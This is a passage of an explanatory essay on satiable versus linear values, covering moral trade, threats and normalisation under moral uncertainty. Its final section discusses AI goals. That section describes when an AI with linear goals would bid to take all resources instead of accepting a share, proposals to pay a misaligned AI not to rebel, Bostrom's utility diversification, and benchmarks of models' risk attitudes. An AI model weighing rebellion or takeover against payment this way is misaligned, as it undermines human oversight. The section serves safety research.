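Suppose the majority owns 99.9% of the galaxies before the trade. The total utilitarians start with 20 million galaxies and end up with nearly a thousand times as many. The majority gains little from receiving distant galaxies in exchange, because it already has more than it needs, but it may still want something else the total utilitarians can provide. Forethought mentions that some people might place special value on our own solar system, want resources sooner, or be less willing to take risks.

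Different attitudes to risk could make trade very attractive. Suppose people with a saturation scale of one star have only a claim to a million distant galaxies, and there is a 50% chance that aliens have already settled all of them. The claim is worth 0.5 to these people, while five guaranteed stars would be worth 0.993. A total utilitarian would trade five stars for the claim, since it yields half a million galaxies on average.

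The timing of a deal could also matter for people who have both satiable private wants and weaker linear ones. Forethought observes that if such people bargained now, they might get most of what they want from goods whose value to them levels off quickly. Once they had those goods, they would care mainly about their linear wants and would be much harder to satisfy.

### Trusting the other side

Ord considers trust the main practical obstacle to moral trade. One difficulty is checking that the other person keeps their promise. Victoria cannot watch everything Paul eats, though they could each deposit money that they would lose if they broke the deal. Forethought expects that superintelligent AI could make unbreakable contracts possible, which would largely solve this problem.

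It is harder to know what the other person would have done without the deal. Paul might have been about to become a vegetarian anyway, in which case Victoria is paying for nothing. Similarly, a group that had never intended to settle distant galaxies could claim that it had, so that total utilitarians would pay it to stay away, and making the contract unbreakable would not help them detect the bluff.

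Moral trade could encourage people to behave worse. Ord notes that someone who sees nothing wrong with eating meat might start doing so hoping that others will pay him to stop. He doubts that this would make moral trade harmful overall, because people would stop offering deals if they thought the offers did more harm than good. That response is less convincing if one person's offers encourage bad behaviour that mainly affects others.

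### Why two linear views gain less

Total utilitarians can easily give a few stars to people who want only a few, but they would find it much harder to compromise with others who also want every star, unless the same resources can serve both groups.

Suppose two groups have different linear values and each owns half of the stars. If each uses its own share as it pleases, it achieves half of what it could with all the stars. Now suppose they find a hybrid use of resources that is h times as good as the best possible use by each group's standards. If they devote all the stars to it, each achieves a fraction h of its maximum, so both gain only if h is greater than 0.5. With h = 0.9, each achieves 90% instead of 50%. With h = 0.1, each achieves only 10% and would do five times better by keeping its own stars.

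Forethought calls views resource-compatible if people can almost completely satisfy both with the same resources. For example, hedonists might care only about bliss, while others care mainly about wisdom. The two groups could agree to create a society of people who are both very blissful and very wise. But if the best way to produce bliss is a specific kind of simple experience, adding wisdom could eliminate most of the bliss. Forethought thinks this is likely when both groups want to get the most value from every resource.

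People with similar values may have even less to gain from trade. In another of Forethought's examples, Annie and Bob both care about worship but believe in different gods, while Claudia cares about the environment. Annie and Bob cannot worship both gods with the same act, so each might gain more by trading with Claudia than with the other.

Groups with opposing aims can still benefit from trade if they would otherwise cancel out each other's efforts. Ord imagines one person who plans to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity and another who plans to give $1,000 to a gun control charity. Both would prefer that the $2,000 went to Oxfam, so they agree to give it there. Two groups with linear values could similarly agree not to waste stars fighting each other. This would save what they would have lost in the fight, but it would not give both of them nearly everything they want. What people with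 linear values can achieve therefore depends mostly on the share of resources they have before trading.

### When a share is not enough

Bostrom and colleagues limit their cornucopia argument to satiable values that have some support and no direct opposition, and that compete with other values only because resources are limited. Division can fail when these conditions do not hold, even if resources are abundant.

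Two groups may want the same place. For example, one might want Earth to become a wilderness without people, while the other wants to go on living in its ancestral cities. Each needs only one planet, but it has to be Earth. A total utilitarian living on Earth would move in exchange for a slightly better star, but these two groups cannot compensate each other so easily, because extra galaxies are worth almost nothing to either of them. They might divide Earth's surface if half of it would give each group most of what it wants. Otherwise, they could flip a coin, which would give each group an even chance without a fight. Ord suggests lotteries for some choices where people cannot agree.

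Giving people their own share of resources cannot satisfy those who want something prohibited throughout the universe. How much others lose from such a prohibition depends on what it rules out. A ban on torture might not reduce the value a total utilitarian hopes for, but a ban on creating digital minds could eliminate almost all of it by reducing the number of future lives from 10^58 to 10^35, on estimates from Bostrom and colleagues.

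Trade can help when people do not care much about the behaviour at issue. Forethought suggests that if most people were indifferent to the welfare of digital minds, a minority who cared could pay the majority to treat those minds better. Majority voting may prevent such deals, because a majority could ban something it hardly cares about even though a minority values it highly. Forethought compares this to how most rich countries criminalise psychedelic drugs.

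Division also fails if one side thinks the other's use of its share is harmful. Moorhouse and MacAskill showed that, on a bounded view that counts goods and bads separately, a single star's worth of bads is enough to spoil the future. To add this to the allocation model, suppose that for every billion stars used for the linear value, the satiable hypothesis counts one star's worth of bads, and that goods and bads each follow the bounded curve with a saturation scale of one star. At even odds, the possible divisions have the following values.

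| Division of the stars | Linear value | Satiable value | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 stars for the satiable value, the rest for the linear one | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Half for each | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| None for the linear value | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

Here the even split is worse than either extreme. To keep the bads below a tenth of a star's worth, the agent could use only 100 million of the 10^22 stars for the linear value. It would do much better to look for a way of producing the linear value without the bads, even if that produced considerably less of it. If the change reduced the linear value by 10% but removed the bads, the expected value would rise from 0.5 to 0.95.

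### Threats

People can also use what others care about against them. In one of Forethought's examples, Bob cares a great deal about animals and Alice does not. Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources. Whether he gives in or refuses, Bob will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without Alice. In moral trade, by contrast, both people prefer the deal to never having met.

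Alice could instead threaten to destroy something Bob values, or to stop producing it. Forethought worries less about these threats because threatening to cause harm usually gives a threatener more leverage with the same resources. This seems especially likely when Bob's values limit how much good things can matter to him but not how much bad things can. He would hardly care about losing a distant galaxy, but a threat to fill that galaxy with suffering could make him give up almost anything.

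If people carry out their threats, the damage depends on how heavily bads weigh against goods. Suppose they devote 1% of all resources to creating the worst things possible. If bads and goods have equal weight, the future loses only two percentage points of its potential value, one for the missing goods and one for the bads. If bads weigh a hundred times as much as goods, the 1% outweighs all the good the other 99% can produce, making the future worse than nothing.

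Forethought examines whether the future would be "mostly great" if people carried out threats that used a small but meaningful share of its resources. "Mostly great" means more than half as good as the best feasible future.

| Type of moral view | Result if people carry out some threats |
|---|---|
| Bounded, goods and bads counted jointly, bads not much weightier | A mostly-great future is likely |
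| Bounded, goods and bads counted jointly, bads much weightier | A mostly-great future is unlikely |
| Bounded, goods and bads counted separately, with a floor at least as far from zero as the ceiling | The future probably reaches both limits, so its value is zero at best |
| Bounded, goods and bads counted separately, with no floor or a very low one | The future is probably worse than nothing |
| Unbounded, bads not much weightier | Uncertain, and plausible only if the view is unusually compatible with others |
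| Unbounded, bads much weightier | A mostly-great future is unlikely |

Joint and separate counting give different results if, for example, threats fill 1% of 10^22 stars with bads. There are then 10^20 stars' worth of bads and almost a hundred times as many goods. With joint counting and equal weights, subtracting the bads still leaves far more than enough goods to saturate the value. With separate counting, both totals are far beyond the saturation scale, so the goods and bads cancel out.

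Forethought thinks compromise and trade would lead to a mostly-great future on all of these views except the linear ones, if people could prevent these threats. It therefore recommends trying hard to prevent them, even if that requires significant sacrifices, and giving easily satisfied views the small share of resources they need.

These conclusions are tentative. Forethought says it has not studied threats in depth, and that little public research exists, partly because drawing attention to the subject could make threats more common. Nobody knows how often people in a technologically advanced society would carry out threats. A well-informed person might make only threats they expected to work, and so rarely have to act on them. But even successful threats could transfer resources from people who refuse to threaten others to people who are willing. If people with better moral views are less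 willing to make threats, extortion could leave them with very little.

Laws against blackmail and extortion offer some protection against threats today. But Forethought notes that no legal system has yet defined these crimes in a way that rules out every threat to destroy something of value, and it may be very hard to distinguish threats from legitimate bargaining objectively. For example, a total utilitarian who refuses to trade unless others give up more of their galaxies could be making a threat or just bargaining hard.

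## How much weight insatiable hypotheses should get

If an agent considers the two hypotheses equally likely and divides 10^22 stars by the earlier formula, it gives 51 stars to the satiable value. This result assumes that the whole endowment is equally valuable on both hypotheses, which neither hypothesis supports. Without that assumption, the same probabilities can lead to very different choices.

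The formula came from maximising expected moral value. The agent multiplies an option's value on each hypothesis by the agent's credence in that hypothesis (how probable the agent thinks it is), then adds up the results. Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology*, find this more plausible than following the theory that seems most likely. Someone might have only 10% credence in the theory she finds most likely, and following it could mean choosing an option she is 90% sure is much worse.

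Adding values from different theories requires a common unit, but a theory's preferences between gambles don't determine its unit. Greaves and Ord compare four people at an average welfare of 50 with sixteen people at 25. The larger population is better by 200 on the total view and worse by 25 on the average view, so with equal credence in the two views it seems better by 87.5. Multiplying every value on the average view by a million would reverse this result without changing any choice an average utilitarian makes. A rule for fixing the units is called a normalisation.

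### Two decisions

The first decision is between a guaranteed common-sense utopia and a gamble that gives the best feasible future with probability q and extinction with probability 1 − q. In an illustration by Moorhouse and MacAskill, common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 as much as the best feasible future on a linear hypothesis and 0.8 as much on a bounded one. Suppose an agent has equal credence in the two hypotheses.

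If extinction is worth 0 and the best future 1 on both hypotheses, common-sense utopia is worth 0.4 on average and the gamble is worth q, so the agent should gamble if q is above about 40%. If instead extinction is worth 0 and common-sense utopia 1 on both, the best future is worth 10,000 on the linear hypothesis and 1.25 on the bounded one. That is about 5,000 on average, so the agent should gamble if q is above about 0.02%. This threshold is 2,000 times lower, although the agent's beliefs are the same.

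The gap would be far larger with realistic numbers. If common-sense utopia is worth one star out of 10^22 on the linear hypothesis, the first threshold is still 40%, while the second is about 2 in 10^22.

The second decision is how to divide R stars. Suppose that the first small unit of resources is equally valuable on both hypotheses, and let p be the agent's credence in the linear one. If y stars go to the satiable value, expected value is

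W(y) = p·(R − y) + (1 − p)·s·(1 − e^(−y/s)).

Moving another star costs p and gains (1 − p)·e^(−y/s), so the agent does best with

y = s·ln[(1 − p)/p].

The size of the endowment has dropped out. The table shows the results for a saturation scale of one star.

| Credence in the linear hypothesis | Stars for the satiable value, if the endowment is equally valuable on both | Stars, if the first unit is equally valuable on both | Satiable value achieved in the second case |
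|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 55 | 4.6 | 99% |
| 10% | 53 | 2.2 | 89% |
| 40% | 51 | 0.4 | 33% |
| 50% or more | 51 or slightly fewer | 0 | 0% |

At even odds, the satiable value gets no resources, because the first unit devoted to it is worth no more in expectation than a unit devoted to the linear value, and each later unit is worth less.

The result also depends on what counts as the "first unit". If the hypotheses agree on the value of the whole first star, the satiable value gets about half a star if the agent gives the two hypotheses equal credence. Suppose they agree instead on the value of one happy life, but only the linear hypothesis counts digital minds. On Bostrom's figures, each star is then worth 10^14 times as much to the linear hypothesis, and the satiable value gets nothing unless the agent's credence in the linear hypothesis is below about 1 in 10^14.

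### Fixing the ends of the scale

Best-to-zero scaling, which produced the 40% threshold, makes the gap between extinction and the best future the same on every hypothesis. Range scaling instead equalizes the gap between the worst future and the best. The two rules agree if both hypotheses put the worst future at −1.

They give different results if the bounded hypothesis limits how good a future can be but not how bad. In Moorhouse and MacAskill's example of such a view, the worst feasible future has a value of −10,000. Range scaling fits the interval from −10,000 to 1 into the range that the linear hypothesis uses for −1 to 1, so differences between good futures count for very little. The threshold in the first decision falls from 40% to about 0.03%. In the second decision, if filling all 10^22 stars with suffering would be 10^22 times as bad as the best future is good, the satiable value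 gets 0.7 of a star instead of 51. So range scaling protects a satiable value only if its bads are limited too, and the case of common-sense infernotopia made such a limit hard to defend.

Range scaling also ignores everything between the extremes. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, describe Sophie, who can save her family by lying to a murderer at the door. She has 99% credence in a utilitarian theory whose best and worst outcomes are ten billion happy lives and ten billion lives of agony, and 1% in a theory that absolutely forbids lying and divides nearly all actions into two groups, permitted and forbidden. Range scaling treats the lie as equal in badness to forcing ten billion people to live in agony. It therefore implies that Sophie should tell the murderer the truth, even if her credence in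 the absolutist theory were only 0.000001%.

Moorhouse and MacAskill object to any rule that fixes the scale by the best or worst feasible future, because both depend on the size of the universe. When cosmologists learned that the affectable universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought, someone using such a rule would have had to divide the linear view's weight by over a billion in every decision whose effects were of a known size. The news about distant galaxies could have changed her choice between helping a thousand future people and protecting something that only the satiable hypothesis values. They consider it absurd that discovering more room for value would make the linear view irrelevant, since that is the view on which room matters most.

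The objection has less force when the decision is how to divide the resources. Going from one galaxy to 20 billion raises the satiable value's allocation from 27 stars to 51, and the linear value gets the rest. In the first decision, however, the threshold stays at 40% even though the prize is 20 billion times larger on the linear hypothesis.

### Equal say

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues want a rule that gives theories equal influence when an agent has equal credence in them. Making the theories agree on a single case cannot ensure this. If total and average utilitarianism are made to agree about worlds with one person, the total view will determine almost every real choice about population, but if they are made to agree about worlds with 10^100 people, the average view will.

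Cotton-Barratt and colleagues propose equalising the variance of each theory, which is the average squared difference between an option's value and the theory's mean. A theory on which all options are equally good has no influence on any choice, so their first argument measures a theory's influence by how far its values are from being uniform. If distance is measured in the ordinary geometric way, theories at equal distances have equal variance. But the argument supports range scaling if distance depends only on the largest deviation, so they add a second argument based on voting. They ask how much a tiny increase in an agent's credence in a theory would improve the agent's decisions by that theory's own standards, and prove that only variance scaling makes the improvement equal for all theories.

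Variance has to be calculated over some set of options. Using only those in the current decision can produce cycles, in which the agent should choose A over B, B over C and C over A. It also prevents a decision about lying from mattering more to a Kantian than to a utilitarian. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore prefer to use every option an agent might ever face, with each option weighted by how likely the agent would have thought it was to arise before seeing any evidence. They accept that people could rarely calculate this, and offer it as a standard of what is correct rather than a method for making decisions.

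The choice of weights matters a lot for satiable values. As a simplified test, suppose the only options are the best future, common-sense utopia and extinction, and the last two are equally likely.

| Probability of the best future in the weights | Chance of the best future needed to gamble, at equal credence |
|---|---|
| 1 in 3 | 42% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2% |
| 1 in a million | 0.2% |

As the best future becomes rarer, the threshold approaches 0.02%. The variance then comes almost entirely from the difference between common-sense utopia and extinction, so equalising it has the same effect as giving common-sense utopia the same value under each hypothesis. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect variance scaling to give unbounded views more influence over choices with a large upside. This is true in the last two rows but not in the first, where the difference in value between extinction and the best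 future is slightly larger under the bounded hypothesis. The middle row is probably the closest to what they have in mind, since they define a best feasible future as roughly the luckiest outcome in ten thousand.

Variance scaling can also favour satiable values. If the options are all the possible ways of dividing 10^22 stars and each is equally likely, the satiable value is almost at its ceiling in nearly every one. Its variance is therefore tiny, so equalising the variances magnifies its losses in the few cases where it gets too few stars. At even odds between the two hypotheses, it gets 75 stars, compared with 51 when they are scaled so that the whole endowment is equally valuable on both.

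A critic could reject the aim of equal say altogether because theories, unlike people, can't be treated unfairly. On this view, if a theory implies that little is at stake in a decision, an accurate comparison should reflect that. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues raise this objection and disagree among themselves about whether equal say has any bearing on how theories really compare. A collaborator on the work writes in the post *Intertheoretic utility comparison* that the search for a principled rule failed in a certain sense. The post also notes that no rule of this kind can avoid being swayed by irrelevant alternatives unless it ignores unanimous preferences or lets one theory dictate the outcome. An example of this influence is distant galaxies affecting a choice about a thousand people.

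### Matching theories where they agree

Another approach is to find something two theories value in the same way and use it to set the scale. A total utilitarian and someone who counts only people alive today presumably agree about the value of curing a living person's illness, since their dispute is about who else counts.

Moorhouse and MacAskill extend this to satiable values in two steps. First, they compare a linear view with a view that has a ceiling on goods but no floor on bads. Both give the same answer in every choice that involves only bads, so it is natural to give suffering the same weight on both. Second, they compare the view that has only a ceiling with one that has both a ceiling and a floor. Both give the same answer in every choice between good futures, so it is natural to give the ceiling the same value on both. Together, these comparisons link the linear view to the fully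 bounded one. In their example, the best future is worth 10,000 on the linear view and 1 on the bounded view, while common-sense utopia is worth 1 and 0.8 respectively. The threshold in the first decision is again about 0.02%.

They apply the different methods to a further choice, with credence divided equally among the three views.

| Option | Best future | Common-sense utopia | Extinction | Dystopia |
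|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-focused | 5% | 90% | 5% | 0% |
| Upside-focused | 70% | 0% | 20% | 10% |

If the dystopia is the worst feasible future, best-to-zero scaling gives the safe option a value of 0.53 and the upside-focused option a value of −333, which is far worse than extinction. Pairwise comparison gives them values of 167 and 1,667, so the upside-focused option is ten times as good. Moorhouse and MacAskill report that variance scaling makes the two nearly equal, with the safe option slightly ahead.

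Pairwise comparison arguably best describes what the theories disagree about, but it puts no limit on how large the stakes can get. Forethought illustrates this with uncertainty about how much better the best use of resources is than ordinary uses. Someone who thinks it is probably ten times better but could be a thousand times better should also consider a hundred thousand times and ten billion times. If the stakes rise by a larger factor than credence falls at each step, each more extreme hypothesis matters more than the last, and the expected value of the best use may have no finite limit. The same could happen with linear hypotheses that differ in how much value a star can produce.

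### How the total view takes over

In population ethics, Greaves and Ord consider an agent who divides her credence among the total view, the average view, variable-value views and person-affecting views. They show that in several kinds of decision, once enough people are involved, the option the total view recommends has the highest expected moral value. This holds for any nonzero credence in the total view, as long as the units stay fixed as the population grows.

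This is because the stakes on the total view keep growing relative to the stakes on any opposing view in the list. If the choice is about extinction or settling space, the total view's stakes grow with the population while the opposing stakes stay limited. If the choice is about adding one person whose life is good but below average, the total view's stakes stay the same while the opposing stakes shrink, because one more person hardly changes the average of a large enough population. An agent unsure between the total and average views should therefore defer to the total view precisely when the population is large. This is the opposite of Hurka's view that extra people matter less when the population is already large.

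To see whether this would happen in practice, Greaves and Ord assume that the total view and a person-affecting view agree about the value of welfare for people alive now. In their first example, humanity has an expected million years left, with seven billion people per century. The present generation can give up 0.1% of its lifetime welfare to reduce the risk of imminent extinction by 1 in 100,000. The net benefit of this sacrifice on the total view is 99 times its cost on the person-affecting view. The agent should therefore make the sacrifice if her credence in the total view is more than about 1% of her credence in the person-affecting view.

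In their second example, people give up 10% of their quality of life for a century to settle 100,000 planets. Each settlement lasts 200,000 years, with a tenth of Earth's population and half its quality of life. On the total view, the gain is now a hundred million times the loss, so a credence of about 1 in 100 million in that view is enough to favor settlement.

The winning theory might not be the total view. If the agent also has credence in critical-level views, these and the total view together act as a single critical-level view. For example, 40% credence in the total view and 10% in a view with a critical level of k have the same effect as 50% credence in a view with a critical level of k/5. If most future lives would fall below the combined level, the combined view would count against expansion just as strongly. Greaves and Ord also warn that the result is much less secure under statistical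 rules such as range or variance scaling.

Greaves and Ord defend letting stakes count by comparing it with insurance. People sensibly insure their homes even if the chance of ever making a claim is well under 1%, because the loss would be so large. Greaves and Ord think nobody who has studied the problems of population ethics honestly should have less than about 1% credence in the total view and its critical-level relatives, so these theories are not far-fetched. The actions recommended in their examples are also not repugnant on other views, which at worst count mildly against them.

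The insurance comparison fits the first decision in this section much less well. Suppose that the agent has 1% credence in the linear hypothesis, that the two hypotheses agree on the value of common-sense utopia, and that 10^22 stars are within reach. She should give up the guaranteed utopia for a 1 in 10^20 chance of the best future. An insurance premium is a small sacrifice, whereas here she accepts near-certain extinction because of a view she is 99% sure is false. This resembles fanaticism within a single theory, except that the value of the best future is discounted by a small credence in the theory as well as by a small probability of the outcome.

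In the second decision, the same agent gives 4.6 stars to the satiable value, enough to achieve 99% of what that value can attain. A single theory determines the decision only when the choice is all or nothing, or when her credence in that theory is high.

Greaves and Ord accept that some results of this kind count against maximising expected moral value. For example, a minuscule credence that setting cats on fire is enormously good should not outweigh near-certainty that it is terrible. They also show that any nonzero credence in the total view commits an agent who maximises expected moral value to something close to the Repugnant Conclusion in practice, with lives barely above the combined critical level. They favour modifying the approach only for extremely small probabilities and extremely large stakes, though they don't think it unreasonable to reject it entirely.

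### Limiting any one theory's influence

Several proposals avoid this problem by limiting a theory's influence to roughly the agent's credence in it. Nick Bostrom and others suggested imagining a parliament in which delegates represent the competing theories. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2024) explain in *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* that the parliament decides by deliberation, so a theory cannot determine the decision simply by assigning enormous numbers to outcomes.

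The parliament's choices in the two decisions would depend on its voting rule. Under simple majority voting, delegates with 51% of the seats could impose the gamble or forbid it. Delegates for the satiable hypothesis could easily get a few stars in return for their votes on something else, since a few stars are worth so little to the linear side. If they had nothing to trade, a linear majority would have no reason to give them any.

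Greaves and Cotton-Barratt replace the debate with bargaining theory. A standard method, the Nash bargaining solution, measures each side's gain over what it would get if talks failed. It raises each gain to the power of the agent's credence in that side's hypothesis, then selects the option for which the product of the two results is highest. The units no longer matter, because multiplying all of one side's values by a constant changes every product by the same factor.

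If both sides would get nothing without an agreement, the threshold in the first decision is 0.0001^p × 0.8^(1−p), which is 0.9% at equal credence. In the second decision, the satiable value gets 51 stars at equal credence. It got the same number when the endowment was equally valuable on both hypotheses, but this result requires no assumption about how the hypotheses compare.

The result of bargaining depends heavily on what happens if talks fail. If each side would keep half of the stars, the satiable side would already have more than it can use, so it would not want any stars the linear side could offer. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find bargaining somewhat less prone to fanaticism than maximising expected value, but tentatively conclude that maximising expected value is better.

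The simplest way to cap a theory's influence is to give it a share of the resources. In *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, Lloyd imagines a donor with 60% credence in a theory that favours global health charities and 40% in one that favours future generations. It seems natural for her to split her money 60 to 40. Lloyd claims that no earlier theory of moral uncertainty supported this answer, and defends one that gives each moral theory control of a share of her resources proportional to her credence in it. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant say in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* that philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars in roughly this way.

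Proportional shares suit a donor with limited funds much better than a civilisation with 10^22 stars. If the two theories are equally likely, half of the stars would go to a value that needs only a few. Trade between the theories could correct this. *Wheeling and dealing* (Plant, 2022) explores an approach in which imagined agents for each theory receive such shares and then bargain. The satiable theory's agent might give up nearly all its stars if the linear theory's agent agreed to avoid some risk of extinction. The first decision has no resources to divide, but the decision-maker could instead divide the chance of deciding between the theories, by taking the gamble with probability p.

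The table compares the methods at two levels of credence in the linear hypothesis. The variance figures use a weight of 1 in 10,000 for the best future in the first decision and equal weights for all divisions in the second.

| Method | Chance of the best future needed, p = 50% | Chance needed, p = 1% | Stars for the satiable value, p = 50% | Stars, p = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-to-zero | 40% | 79% | 51 | 55 |
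| Variance | 2% | 57% | 75 | 80 |
| Agreement on common-sense utopia or the first unit | 0.02% | 1% | 0 | 4.6 |
| Nash bargaining, with nothing if talks fail | 0.9% | 73% | 51 | 55 |
| Proportional shares, without trade | Gamble half the time | Gamble 1% of the time | Half of them | 99% of them |

Under most of these methods, an agent who is nearly sure that value is satiable would refuse long odds. The exception, which also has the most natural interpretation, measures both hypotheses in the same concrete units. When dividing resources, the methods disagree much less about what matters to each side. All except proportional shares leave the linear value with practically everything, and all except agreement on the first unit fully satisfy the satiable value at even odds.

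### Whether our universe is too small

In a 2014 post on the forum LessWrong, the cryptographer Wei Dai raised a puzzle about moral parliaments. Delegates with linear values care most about universes where a civilisation could achieve the most, so they would trade away their votes in a small universe for more votes in a large one. If our universe turned out to be small, they would already have given up their influence here.

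Suppose that the delegates are split equally between the two hypotheses, and think it equally likely that 10^22 or 10^40 stars are in reach. In either case they must choose between common-sense utopia and a 1% chance of the best future. Without a deal, a coin flip decides which side makes the choice. The linear delegates could offer to accept common-sense utopia in the small universe if the others let them gamble 60% of the time in the large one. This raises the satiable side's expected value from 0.41 to 0.56. The linear side gains too, because its chance of gambling in the large universe rises from 50% to 60%, and that universe offers 10^18 times as much. If everyone then learns that only 10^22 stars are in reach, the agent chooses common-sense utopia every time, although her credence in the linear hypothesis is still 50%.

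Under range scaling, the opposite happens, and discovering that the universe is larger reduces the linear view's weight. Maximising expected moral value with fixed units avoids both results, because the agent evaluates each universe separately and linear values dominate the choice in either one.

The puzzle doesn't depend on such a deal having been made before astronomers measured the universe. Nobody made one, and it is unclear why an agent should honour a bargain that her imagined delegates would have made. But Ord warns that the standard cosmological model is unsettled, so there is some chance that far more resources are in reach than current estimates suggest. Linear delegates meeting today would still care mostly about that possibility, and could still trade away their influence over the more likely case.

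They would have much less to sell when dividing the stars. Even in the small universe, the satiable delegates want only a few dozen of the 10^22 stars, so they have no reason to buy the rest.

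## Giving an AI satiable goals

An AI system with its own goals may one day have to choose between accepting a share of resources that people offer it and trying to take everything. How large the share must be for the AI to accept it depends mostly on whether the AI's goals are satiable.

### A share or a bid for everything

Suppose that an AI is certain to receive a fraction a of all resources if it cooperates. If it instead bids for everything, it succeeds with probability q and otherwise gets nothing. This is the double-or-nothing test with a much larger prize. An AI with linear goals bids whenever q is greater than a. An AI with the bounded curve and R stars in reach bids when

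q > (1 − e^(−aR/s))/(1 − e^(−R/s)).

With 10^22 stars, the AI bids if its chance of success is higher than the following.

| AI's goals | Offered five stars | Offered a millionth of all stars |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 5 in 10^22 | 1 in a million |
| Logarithmic, s = one star | 3.5% | 73% |
| Bounded, s = one star | 99.3% | Almost 100% |
| Bounded, s = one galaxy | 1 in 100 billion | Almost 100% |
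| Bounded, s = a tenth of all stars | 5 in 10^21 | 1 in 100,000 |

Offering an AI a millionth of the endowment, about 20,000 galaxies, does little to restrain it if it values resources linearly. A ceiling on value doesn't help much either if the AI needs a large part of the endowment to approach it. The offer works when it is many times the AI's saturation scale.

Anna Salamon gave an early version of this argument in *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, a talk based on joint work with Carl Shulman. She imagined an AI that wants up to n copies of a particular genome. If n is small, the AI prefers a guaranteed trillionth of the universe to a 10% chance of all of it, but if n is as large as the universe can hold, it prefers the 10% chance. If n is far larger than that, the AI may care most about a tiny chance that unknown physics would give it access to vastly more resources.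 A larger share of the universe might not make its physics experiments proportionally more likely to succeed, so even this AI could be fairly cautious.

### Paying an AI to cooperate

*Risk-Averse AIs* (Thornley and MacAskill, 2026) proposes that companies train AI systems to be risk-averse in resources, whatever else the systems care about. If an AI then turned out to be misaligned, with goals its developers did not intend, people could pay it not to rebel. The paper recommends preferences with constant absolute risk aversion, which follow the bounded curve. In its main example, the saturation scale is $100.

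Suppose this AI thinks that a rebellion has a 50% chance of success and that there is a 51% chance people will pay what they promise. An offer of $394 is then enough, because it provides 98% of the attainable value, and 51% of that is slightly more than the 50% the AI expects from rebelling. If the AI discounts future payments at 10% a year, $394 is worth about 10 cents a day. A linear AI would demand over half of the universe. With a saturation scale of $1 million, the price would be $3.94 million, or about $1,000 a day, which Thornley and MacAskill think could still be worth paying for superintelligent labour.

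Once the payment is far above the saturation scale, the AI cooperates if it thinks it is more likely to be paid than to rebel successfully. Its trust that it will be paid therefore matters more than the size of the offer. Thornley and MacAskill suggest building that trust through a long record of small payments and through legal commitments, such as a charitable trust for AI systems. The method fails with an AI that is nearly certain it would win, so they hope to make deals with earlier, weaker systems. Those systems might reveal their real goals or help to align their successors.

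A very low saturation scale causes a different problem, because it can make the AI prefer a small theft that is very likely to succeed. Suppose the AI could steal $10 with a 99% chance of success. With a scale of $100, it would still prefer the 51% chance of $394, but with a scale below about $14, it would steal.

### Utility diversification

Bostrom (2014), in *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, considered what to do if programmers might fail to give a superintelligent AI the right goal. He suggested giving it a mixture of goals. If human values need few resources, he argued, it may matter more that the AI gives them some weight than that it gives no weight to anything else. Leaving out a tiny term and the case where U1 is negative, his formula is

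U = U1 · (1 + γU2),

where U1 is the main goal and may have no upper limit, U2 is a bounded goal with values from 0 to 1, and γ is the weight of the bounded goal.

Suppose a mistake makes U1 the number of paperclips, while U2 is a human value that follows the bounded curve with a saturation scale of one star. With 10^22 stars and γ = 0.1, the AI does best by leaving about 48 stars for the human value. With γ at one in a million, it still leaves 37. Because the formula multiplies the goals, changing the units of U1 doesn't change the best allocation, so the programmers avoid the normalisation problem.

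They would still need to specify the human value correctly, and Bostrom's main proposal tries to avoid this too. He suggests defining U2 as the fraction of alien AIs that have built some object that takes few resources to make, such as a particular data file. The AI would then give aliens influence over its galaxies in return for these objects, and some of the aliens might use that influence to help humans. Bostrom calculates that an AI with 10^11 galaxies would trade away 10^9 of them to raise U2 by one percentage point, though his formula gives about 10^8. Even if only a millionth of those 10^8 galaxies went to human interests, people would have 100 galaxies. The scheme assumes that AIs can trade without ever communicating, by predicting one another, which is highly speculative.

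An AI given an added satiable goal in this way is still insatiable overall. It would want every star for paperclips and would take large risks to get them, though people would keep a small share if it won. Bostrom also warns against including goals that might be actively harmful, and thinks the case for mixtures is weaker when the human values are insatiable.

### How current models treat risk

In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) asked language models to choose between a guaranteed amount and a gamble with two equally likely payoffs. In one experiment, the payoffs were half and one and a half times their average, which ranged from $10 to $10 million. The researchers offered 41 guaranteed amounts for each average and asked each question 50 times. The guaranteed amount at which a model is indifferent shows how much of the average payoff it would give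 up to avoid the risk.

| Model | Given up at $10 | Given up at $10 million | η that fits at $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% | 1.9 |
| Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash | About 5% | About 15% | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | About 0% | 8% | 0.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3-8B | Within 4% of zero | Within 4% of zero | Near 0 |
| Bounded curve, s = $100 | 1% | 50% | None |

The last column gives the elasticity of marginal utility that would lead someone with no other wealth to make the same choice. The last row shows Thornley and MacAskill's example curve. Four of the models become more cautious as the stakes rise, as an agent with satiable goals would, but they remain far from that curve.

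OpenAI's models have also become less cautious over time. GPT-4.1 was indifferent between a gamble worth 10 tokens on average and a guaranteed 7.57 tokens. For GPT-5.6 the figure was 9.49, which was almost exactly risk-neutral on the researchers' scale. Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that newer models increasingly just calculate the expected value. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) reports a similar contrast, with reasoning models closer to rational choice than conversational ones and less sensitive to how the gambles were framed.

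Five of the nine models in the token experiments were more cautious on a person's behalf than on their own. Kimi K3, for example, was indifferent at 9.60 tokens for itself and 7.76 for a person. When the researchers said that the tokens would determine something else, such as extra computing power for the model or money for a person, 18 of the 20 statistically reliable changes were towards greater caution.

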